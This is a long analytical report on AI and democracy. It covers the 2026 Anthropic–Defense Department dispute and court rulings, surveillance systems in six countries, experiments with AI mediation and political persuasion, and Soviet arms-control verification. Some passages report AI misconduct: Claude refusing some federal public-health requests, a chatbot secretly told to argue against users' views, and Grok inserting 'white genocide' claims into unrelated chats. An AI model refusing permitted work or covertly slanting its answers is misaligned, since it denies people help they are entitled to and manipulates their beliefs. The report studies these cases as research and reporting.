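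These tools probably make officers more productive, but most of the expansion in enforcement came from money and recruitment. Congress gave ICE about $75 billion in July 2025, and ICE said the following January that it had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000. The administration had to recruit those 12,000 people, so AI had not yet freed the president from needing them. The government has mostly used AI to do more of what it had already decided to do. The merged data could matter more later, because a future president would inherit it along with better software for searching it.

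### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) had a public dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, over what the government may do with AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without a person making the decision.

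In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

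The second argument is similar to Rozenshtein's. Some surveillance is lawful mainly because nobody expected a government to have enough staff to do it. For instance, officials may be allowed to read any one person's public posts, but until recently they could not read everyone's and compile a file on each person. A contract that permits all lawful uses would permit such surveillance unless Congress or the courts changed the law.

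On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department's partners, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws.

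The department held, reasonably, that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not have a veto. It also feared that Claude might fail during an operation. Its concern grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. But the worry about refusals had some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the federal public health agency, although Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

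The evidence that Anthropic posed a security threat was weak. After the department installed a model, the company could not alter it, shut it down or see what people asked it. The department could also test each new version before using it. Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger. The day after he signed the designation, one of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. If the department had only wanted a supplier with fewer conditions, it could have ended the contract, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

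Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because each law has its own route for challenges. The courts reached opposite results:

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Final ruling | 27 August 2026, by Judge Rita Lin | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | A defence procurement law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems | A broader 2018 law, which the majority read as covering anyone who might manipulate a product |
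| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down this designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on business with military contractors | Upheld the department's exclusion of Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work on them |

The rulings differ partly because they rest on different laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. It held that the broader law requires no bad motive, because the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic cannot reach models once they are installed, but the majority reasoned that the department would need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one through training.

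That reasoning could apply to any AI developer, since they all shape their models through training. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", which is also true of Claude's competitors. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. Her warning seems right, because the ruling lets a defence secretary attach a damaging label to a supplier that insists on limits, as well as choose another supplier. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

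Lin's ruling also has limits. She said the department was free to choose its suppliers, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president lacked the authority to tell agencies to stop using its products. She objected to punishing a critic without due process, so a future administration that gave better reasons and followed the procedures might get much the same result.

The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

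By the rough test, the punishment of Anthropic does not count as backsliding caused by AI, because presidents could threaten government contractors long before chatbots existed. AI matters more to what the department was trying to obtain. If AI carries out surveillance in place of officials, resistance to illegal orders will depend largely on how companies train their models and what their contracts prohibit. Anthropic's limits were a weak safeguard even before the dispute, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them. The department also had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the break with Anthropic.

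### Surveillance systems in six countries

The American cases raise the question of how much a country's regime type affects the way it uses AI. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examined this in June by comparing six systems. They expected the features that help a government act in authoritarian ways to differ between regimes. They used company documents, audits, procurement notices and investigative reporting to trace each system through ten stages:

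- the original idea
- the public justification
- procurement
- design
- integration with other systems
- testing
- launch
- outside oversight
- built-in safeguards
- the system's current state.

| System | Country | Purpose | A problem the study identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reading licence plates | Police give vague reasons for searches, which makes audits ineffective |
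| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Officers have wide discretion and follow inconsistent procedures |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Israel | Recommending military targets in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
| IJOP | China | Policing Xinjiang | It combines medical, utility and location data to monitor Uyghurs |
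| Sfera | Russia | Paying metro fares by face | Police used it to detain protesters |

The researchers found no clear pattern by regime type. Merged databases, weak rules and ineffective human review appeared in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. Decentralised systems could also be dangerous. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and their owners include businesses and homeowners' associations as well as police. With so many owners, it is hard to say who is responsible for misuse, and informal sharing can help federal agencies get around state privacy laws.

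The study is useful evidence that living in a democracy does not protect people from badly designed surveillance. But it covered only six systems, chosen partly because there was enough public information about them in English, so it cannot show how common these features are in each kind of regime. It also compared systems with very different purposes, and a biased welfare check is far less dangerous than a system that recommends whom to kill. Its regime labels are out of date too. It counted the United States as a liberal democracy, but by Nord and colleagues' newer rating, the Netherlands was the only one in the sample.

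The Netherlands was also the only country whose officials are known to have formally dismantled their system. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck in a pilot, published the results and abandoned it after audits found bias. Lavender may no longer be in use, but nobody has confirmed this, and the other four systems are still expanding. This is only one case, but it suggests that regime type may affect whether a government corrects a harmful system more than whether it builds one. Sania and colleagues left the study of features that might prevent harm to later research, so this does not conflict with their main finding.

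### Anger at AI companies

In *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* ("AI populism and the hyper-authoritarian spiral"), an essay published on 2 December 2026, the AI researcher Matthew Botvinick argues that public anger at AI could make governments' use of it less restrained. He fears that this anger could bring to power leaders who would use AI to dominate everyone else.

Botvinick welcomes the American public's new interest in AI safety and wants federal legislation. But he thinks much of the debate has turned into outrage at data centres and company executives. He says a common theme of the 2026 midterm campaign was that a few corrupt oligarchs had captured the government and were imposing their will on "real Americans". He was struck that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both took up this theme at the same Washington event in September.

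Botvinick works at Anthropic, though he wrote in a personal capacity, and people at AI companies have an interest in calming public anger at the companies. His argument is still plausible, because a politician can dislike AI companies and want their technology. In the dispute with Anthropic, for example, Hegseth justified unrestricted access to Claude by saying that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. A future leader could win an election by promising to break the power of the AI companies, then keep the promise by putting their systems under presidential control, which would also make the president more powerful.

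Voters' anger at companies has also led to antitrust and consumer protection laws, so it does not have to lead to presidential control of AI. The anger would be more dangerous if the only remedy available were to transfer control of AI from company executives to a president. Laws that restricted both the executives and the president would address much of the anger without creating that danger.

### Courts, Congress, the states and the press

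American courts have restrained some of these uses of AI and data. Lin's first ruling, on 26 March, suspended the measures before her within a month of their announcement, and Kollar-Kotelly limited the use of tax records. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued, and in April 2026 the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the designation of Anthropic, partly because the country was at war. Judges seem most willing to restrain the president when a law is specific, and least willing when the president invokes national security.

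Congress has helped constrain the executive mainly through laws it passed long ago. Lin relied on the narrow wording of a procurement law, and Kollar-Kotelly on a tax confidentiality law from the 1970s. Neither ruling required the current Congress to confront the president. Rozenshtein proposes new laws, such as requiring Congress's approval before the executive deploys highly capable AI, but he admits a president could veto them. In July 2025 the Senate did vote 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which left states free to regulate AI.

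Illinois is an example of how a state can limit federal access to surveillance data. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police around the country were searching Flock's licence plate data on behalf of immigration officers. Illinois law restricts such sharing, so the state's secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, ordered an audit. In August he announced that Flock had given federal border officers access to Illinois data, and the company paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies. The state's intervention worked because reporters found the problem, state law prohibited the sharing and an official outside the president's control was willing to enforce that law.

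The administration has since tried to limit the states' role. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. A single national standard would be easier for companies to follow, but striking down state laws before Congress has passed that standard would leave fewer officials able to do what Giannoulias did.

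## Experiments with AI in public debate and political persuasion

Illinois acted against Flock after reporters found out who was using the company's data. Likewise, voters can hold a government to account only if they know roughly what it has done and can argue about it. AI could help by checking facts or helping people who disagree find common ground. But it could also give whoever controls it a cheap way to change voters' minds.

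### Checking politicians

In *AI and democracy* (2026), the economist Lionel Page makes the hopeful case that AI could help ordinary voters check politicians' claims themselves. Finding out whether a minister's figures are right, or whether they contradict what the same minister said three years ago, takes time and expertise. If an AI assistant could do it almost immediately, politicians who expected voters to check would have more reason to be careful. As an example of automated scrutiny, Page cites Rosie, software that Brazilian activists launched in 2016. It searched politicians' expense claims for suspicious ones and published the results.

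Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people, in which those who used AI to research political questions got better at telling true claims from false ones. But ordinary internet searches produced similar gains, and search engines have not made politicians noticeably more honest. For AI to do so, it would have to lead many more people to check claims, and there is little evidence yet on whether it would.

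Chatbots also make mistakes. Just before the American midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported that some voters were asking for this kind of help. Someone who asks a chatbot whom to vote for is relying on its judgement rather than using it to check a politician's.

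Page accepts that his hopeful scenario holds only if the AI serves its user and the companies that build it have little power to slant its answers.

### The Habermas Machine

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Researchers at Google DeepMind named an AI mediator after him. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the "Habermas Machine" in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It works like this:

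1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses these predictions to run a simulated election.
3. The members rank the drafts that did best, and the system returns the winner to them.
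4. Each member privately criticises the winning statement. The system writes revised versions that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank those too.
5. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, who earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statements to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, so this is a fairly weak test of the system. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

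The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of members on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person changing sides in every five groups. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. Some evidence suggested that good statements by human mediators had the same effect as the machine's. AI's main advantage may therefore be that it writes a statement in seconds and could do so for thousands of groups.

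The system sought agreement without simply siding with the majority. In divided groups, the minority made up 29 percent of members on average, and the revised statements gave its views a weight of about 36 percent. Opinions still moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the system does not check facts, so a group that shared a false belief could endorse it. The outcome also had no practical effect, and people might be less willing to compromise if the statement were going to become law.

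Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, and that optimising for it may undermine people's autonomy. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a lasting disagreement in terms that everyone accepts as fair. This is a good answer for the statements they collected, but it is less reassuring about a government that chose both the questions and the system, since it could collect harmonious statements on minor subjects and avoid the important ones.

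Later work has mostly been about scale. A follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), asks whether AI can ease political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma", the difficulty of combining broad participation, serious deliberation and an equal say for everyone. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator but not the participants, who must still read, write and come back. It proposes giving people AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would save a lot of time, but in the 2024 trials people changed their minds after reading and criticising the statements themselves. People who leave that work to a representative may see no reason to accept the result.

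### Online deliberation in Taiwan

Taiwan has connected online deliberation to lawmaking. In 2014, protesters occupied its parliament over a trade bill with China. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, the government then began to work with the "civic hackers" who had supported the protesters. One result was vTaiwan, a public consultation process that uses a website called Polis. People vote on short statements written by other users, and the software groups users who vote alike and shows which statements have support across the groups. The software is much simpler than a language model and does not write anything.

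vTaiwan's best-known successes came early. It helped to break a deadlock over online alcohol sales, and MIT Technology Review reported that the government put the participants' suggestions into a draft bill. Polis's co-founder Colin Megill said that the two sides had never had a chance to engage with each other's ideas, and turned out to be willing to give each other most of what they wanted. The vTaiwan team's own account, quoted in *vTaiwan shows how democracy can be helped by technology*, counts 26 topics, of which 20 contributed to "decisive government action".

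Officials did not have to follow the results of vTaiwan's consultations, and the one it held in 2015 on Uber, the ride-hailing company, did not settle the dispute over regulating it. Fortune (2016) reported that the legislature then raised the maximum fine to T$25 million, the highest in the world, and that Uber complained of a rushed decision "without consultation". In 2019 the transport ministry proposed further restrictions after taxi drivers complained. The ministry told the Taipei Times (2019) that it had consulted everyone involved, while Uber (2019) accused it of ignoring 7,000 public comments. Uber was not a neutral judge of the process, and taxi drivers were entitled to lobby too.

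Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, said that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018. The law professor Beth Noveck quotes him in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* as saying that legislators "don't take it seriously" because they can ignore its recommendations. But similar methods survived inside the government. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, told Noveck in an interview published by archive.tw (2020) that a network of officials inspired by vTaiwan had handled 60 cases.

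Taiwan tried again in March 2024, when 450 citizens met online to discuss how to keep information on large platforms trustworthy, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*. Tang says in remarks on archive.tw that the government turned their ideas into two laws within months, one on digital signatures and one on fraud. Tang also says that scam advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 94 percent in the fraud law's first year, but Tang was promoting the government's own policy, and the drop may have had causes other than the law. The speed is impressive, but the subject was easy, since few voters or politicians defend scam advertisements. Wu Min Hsuan, an activist from the 2014 protests, complained that the government had not tried vTaiwan on harder subjects such as pension reform.

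### The persuasion experiments

Two large studies published in December 2025 tested what happens when researchers tell an AI which side to favour, which the Habermas Machine's designers did not do.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science*, is the larger study. Almost 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The models were told to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The leading models typically moved people by about 10 points compared with a control group, and a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 percent of the change.

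The study also measured what made a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Personal information had a surprisingly small effect, given that campaigns have tried for years to tailor messages to individual voters. Factual claims mattered much more. The models that made the most claims were generally the most persuasive, but their claims were less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Combining the most persuasive methods shifted people's views by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed,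 but 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than truth. A model that has to produce many factual claims probably runs out of accurate ones. Developers might therefore be able to build models that are both persuasive and accurate, although the study did not produce one.

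In the Nature study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the American experiment had more than 2,000 participants, and that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This effect was much smaller than those in the Science study, presumably because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. In a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) noted that the chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-wing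 positions.

Newer models appear more persuasive than ordinary campaigning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven of them with campaign videos in experiments with 19,145 people. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, the chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points, while a video raised it by 13.5. But instructing GPT models to use facts made them less persuasive, so the most effective method in the *Science* study does not work for every model.

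Chatbots can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. This matters for elections because campaigns often gain more by getting supporters to vote than by converting opponents. But voting usually takes more effort than signing a petition, which takes a minute or two.

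### From trials to elections

All these experiments paid people to have a political conversation, and in the Nature study participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Outside a trial, a persuader first has to get the voter's attention. A rough formula shows how much this matters:

effect on the vote = share of voters reached × effect of a conversation × share of the effect left on election day

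Suppose a conversation shifts 21 percent of voters on a ballot proposal and 40 percent of the effect lasts until election day. If everyone had the conversation, the result would move by 8.4 points. If only 5 percent of voters had it, the result would move by 0.42 points, and less if the other side used chatbots too. That could decide a very close vote, but few others.

The figure of 21 percent comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the best test so far of persuasion in ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other users had a normal chatbot for the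 same eight weeks, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The effect of hidden persuasion was barely distinguishable from zero, partly because opportunities for it were rare. Four in ten users never saw a mention of basic income, even though the researchers had chosen a subject related to work and money and added features to encourage users to discuss the economy. Among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was still less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument.

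This result is strong evidence that a company could not quietly change a country's politics with one instruction to its chatbot. It is weaker evidence about what a more determined effort could do, because Velez and colleagues did not train the model to be persuasive and told it to be discreet. They also studied only one policy and no election. However, they expect an even smaller effect on subjects where people have firmer opinions.

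Voters may also start more of these conversations themselves. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation. These shares could grow as people get used to asking chatbots for advice. Campaigns can also approach voters directly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some campaigns used AI text messages in the midterms to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them.

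### Who controls the chatbot

AI that can change minds is useful to almost anyone. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A citizen could ask the same kind of system for the best case against their own opinion. An opposition party could use it to explain a complicated scandal to millions of people, and a government could use it to downplay the scandal.

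Persuasive AI can be cheap. In the Science study, extra training made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Opposition groups, extremists and foreign governments could therefore afford it. Reaching people is harder, which favours whoever owns a chatbot that millions already use. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, so clumsily that people noticed at once.

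Competition limits more careful attempts to slant a chatbot's answers. In the eight-week experiment, users who received hidden persuasion found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that slants its answers therefore risks losing customers if they can switch to another chatbot. In China, switching would make much less difference because every public chatbot must satisfy the same censors. An elected government could also weaken this protection by pressuring all the main suppliers, as the Defense Department pressured one of them over military uses.

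In Page's pessimistic scenario, a government uses the same assistants for surveillance. East Germany's secret police needed about 280,000 employees and informants to watch some 16 million people, and Page worries that a government could instead assign an AI agent to every citizen. An assistant that could help a user check a minister's claims could also report the user's doubts to the police.

Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly send chatbots the same questions and look for politically slanted changes in the answers. This would be fairly cheap and, unlike searching for hidden loyalties, would not require access to a company's code or training data. But auditors must be free to publish what they find, and they are least likely to have that freedom where the government ordered the change.

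## Soviet arms control and the problem of inspecting a closed state

Checking compliance with an international treaty requires more from a government than letting auditors publish their tests of chatbots, because inspectors have to enter the country and look inside its factories and military bases. An AI treaty that included China would require this of a closed autocracy, and the Soviet Union is the best-documented case of other governments seeking such access. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons that had no inspections, then violated it on an enormous scale. In 1987, it signed a missile treaty that let American inspectors into its bases, and it destroyed the missiles.

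### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, although they may do defensive research. Britain's original proposal also banned weapons research and included a way to verify compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to University of Maryland slides (2013) presenting Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history of the Soviet programme.

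When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it said that it had no biological weapons. In fact it had worked on them since 1928, and in 1972 it had begun a second programme that used genetic engineering to make diseases deadlier and harder to treat. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of about 45 sites that claimed to do civilian research. Some 15 percent of the work really was civilian, which made the claim more believable. Many employees heard a different cover story, that they were preparing defences against a germ attack. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, only 30 people had clearance to know that the purpose was offensive. (One of the programme's senior scientists later said that nobody there could have been so naive.)

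The reasons for cheating are still not entirely clear. According to the slides, the second programme began with four scientists who wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1971, apparently because they wanted money for genetics. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the programme also offered Moscow an advantage over its rival. American intelligence may have encouraged the cheating by feeding Soviet agents false reports that the United States had secretly kept its own programme, but no Soviet document found so far mentions those reports.

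### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, maintenance workers at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a vent filter, and the wind carried spores over the neighbourhoods to the south. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents. The true number may be higher, because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records (*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*).

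The Soviet government said that people had eaten infected meat. The lie was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and livestock had died too. Foreigners could not check it because Sverdlovsk was closed to them. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt published the first report in the West that October. American analysts then re-examined satellite pictures from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the base. The pictures made an accident look likely, but they could not show what had leaked.

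The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to review its evidence, and he was not convinced. He had some good reasons to doubt it, since most of the reports were second-hand and the United States had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that later investigations failed to support. In 1988 Soviet scientists presented autopsy data at meetings in the United States, and Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible". The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) described the evidence behind the American accusations as "largely discredited".

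Meselson changed his mind after Russia let his team into the city in 1992. Autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), his team's paper in *Science*, found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the base, in line with the wind. Settling the question took thirteen years and the collapse of the Soviet Union, though a few weeks of inspection could probably have answered it.

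### Defectors and denials

The West learned how large the programme was mainly from people who left it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Internal Soviet papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show how officials in Moscow reacted. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that it was investigating Sverdlovsk and exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the government had said, and the foreign ministry gave way a day later.

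That May the British and American ambassadors protested in private. Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, then sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a misleading memo on the programme. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the American secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons." Accounts differ on how much Gorbachev knew. Hoffman considers his role before the memo unclear, but according to the University of Maryland slides, the Politburo, the party's top committee, set deadlines in 1986 for destroying the stockpiles. Research continued in either case, and officials lied to one another as well as to foreigners.

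British and American experts first visited some of the sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted the violation in 1992 and banned the programme. Russia also promised access to its military laboratories, but its negotiators then insisted on settling rules and definitions first and demanded visits to American military medical laboratories abroad. The visits ended before any inspector reached the Russian military sites.

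### Inspections under the missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed in December 1987, banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 2,692 missiles were to be destroyed, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Crews blew them up, burned them or cut them in half.

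Each side first declared how many missiles it had and where they were, and inspectors then checked these claims in stages. The Federation of American Scientists published the number of inspections up to June 1994:

| Stage | What inspectors did | American inspections of Soviet sites | Soviet inspections of American sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Counted the declared missiles, 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect | 117 | 34 |
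| Elimination | Watched crews destroy them | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | Confirmed that a base had stopped all missile activity | 100 | 27 |
| Short notice | Returned to declared sites to look for cheating | 105 | 105 |

Each side also kept inspectors permanently at the gate of one factory on the other's territory. The Soviet factory made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. Opening every container to check would have shown the Americans how the SS-25 worked, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage. That measurement distinguished the two missiles without revealing much else.

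Short-notice inspections under the INF Treaty began at 20 a year and fell to 10 before they ended in 2001. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations.

### The trade-off between openness and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state may refuse inspections even if it does not plan to cheat, because inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, such as how well defended a base is or how badly equipped the army is. An agreement must therefore make a state open enough for others to catch it cheating, but not so open that they would gain more by exploiting what they had learned than by keeping the agreement. Often no level of openness meets both requirements.

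In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. If we ignore the lower value that states place on the future, the first requirement is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret work produces a weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for complying, which the cheater loses if the work is detected or the weapon appears. G is how much better off the cheater is with the weapon than if caught, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

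Suppose that S is 8, G is 50 and k is 1. If secret work has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the right side is 4, and inspectors need at least a 44 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 14 percent, they need about a 71 percent chance. Suppose also that inspections able to detect cheating more than 60 percent of the time would reveal so much that the other state would prefer to attack. The two states can then reach an agreement when the chance of success is 10 percent, but not when it is 14 percent.

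In the model, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspections would not harm an honest state. The obstacle is whatever else inspectors would see, and closed states tend to have more to hide. Coe and Vaynman contrast a country with a free press, where civilian companies own the relevant sites, with one where the army runs the sites and also helps keep the government in power. Inspections in the second country might expose corruption, a weak economy or dissent among the officers.

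### Iraq, battleships and satellites

Iraq provides the best evidence for the theory. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The agency responsible for hiding the weapons also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide a weapons laboratory. The United States was supporting plots against him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspections threatened the regime. Almost all the obstruction occurred at sites connected with his security. Many American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

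The recordings are convincing because the speakers had little reason to pretend to one another. But Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so protecting Saddam may not have been its only reason for keeping inspectors out.

Democracies have faced the same trade-off. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them under construction. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, because civilian factories could switch quickly to military production and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had, and the minister in charge of its navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

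A 1964 proposal to freeze the number of nuclear missiles failed because it would have required inspectors. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites had become good enough to replace inspectors. The agreement limited launchers because satellites could count them more reliably than missiles.

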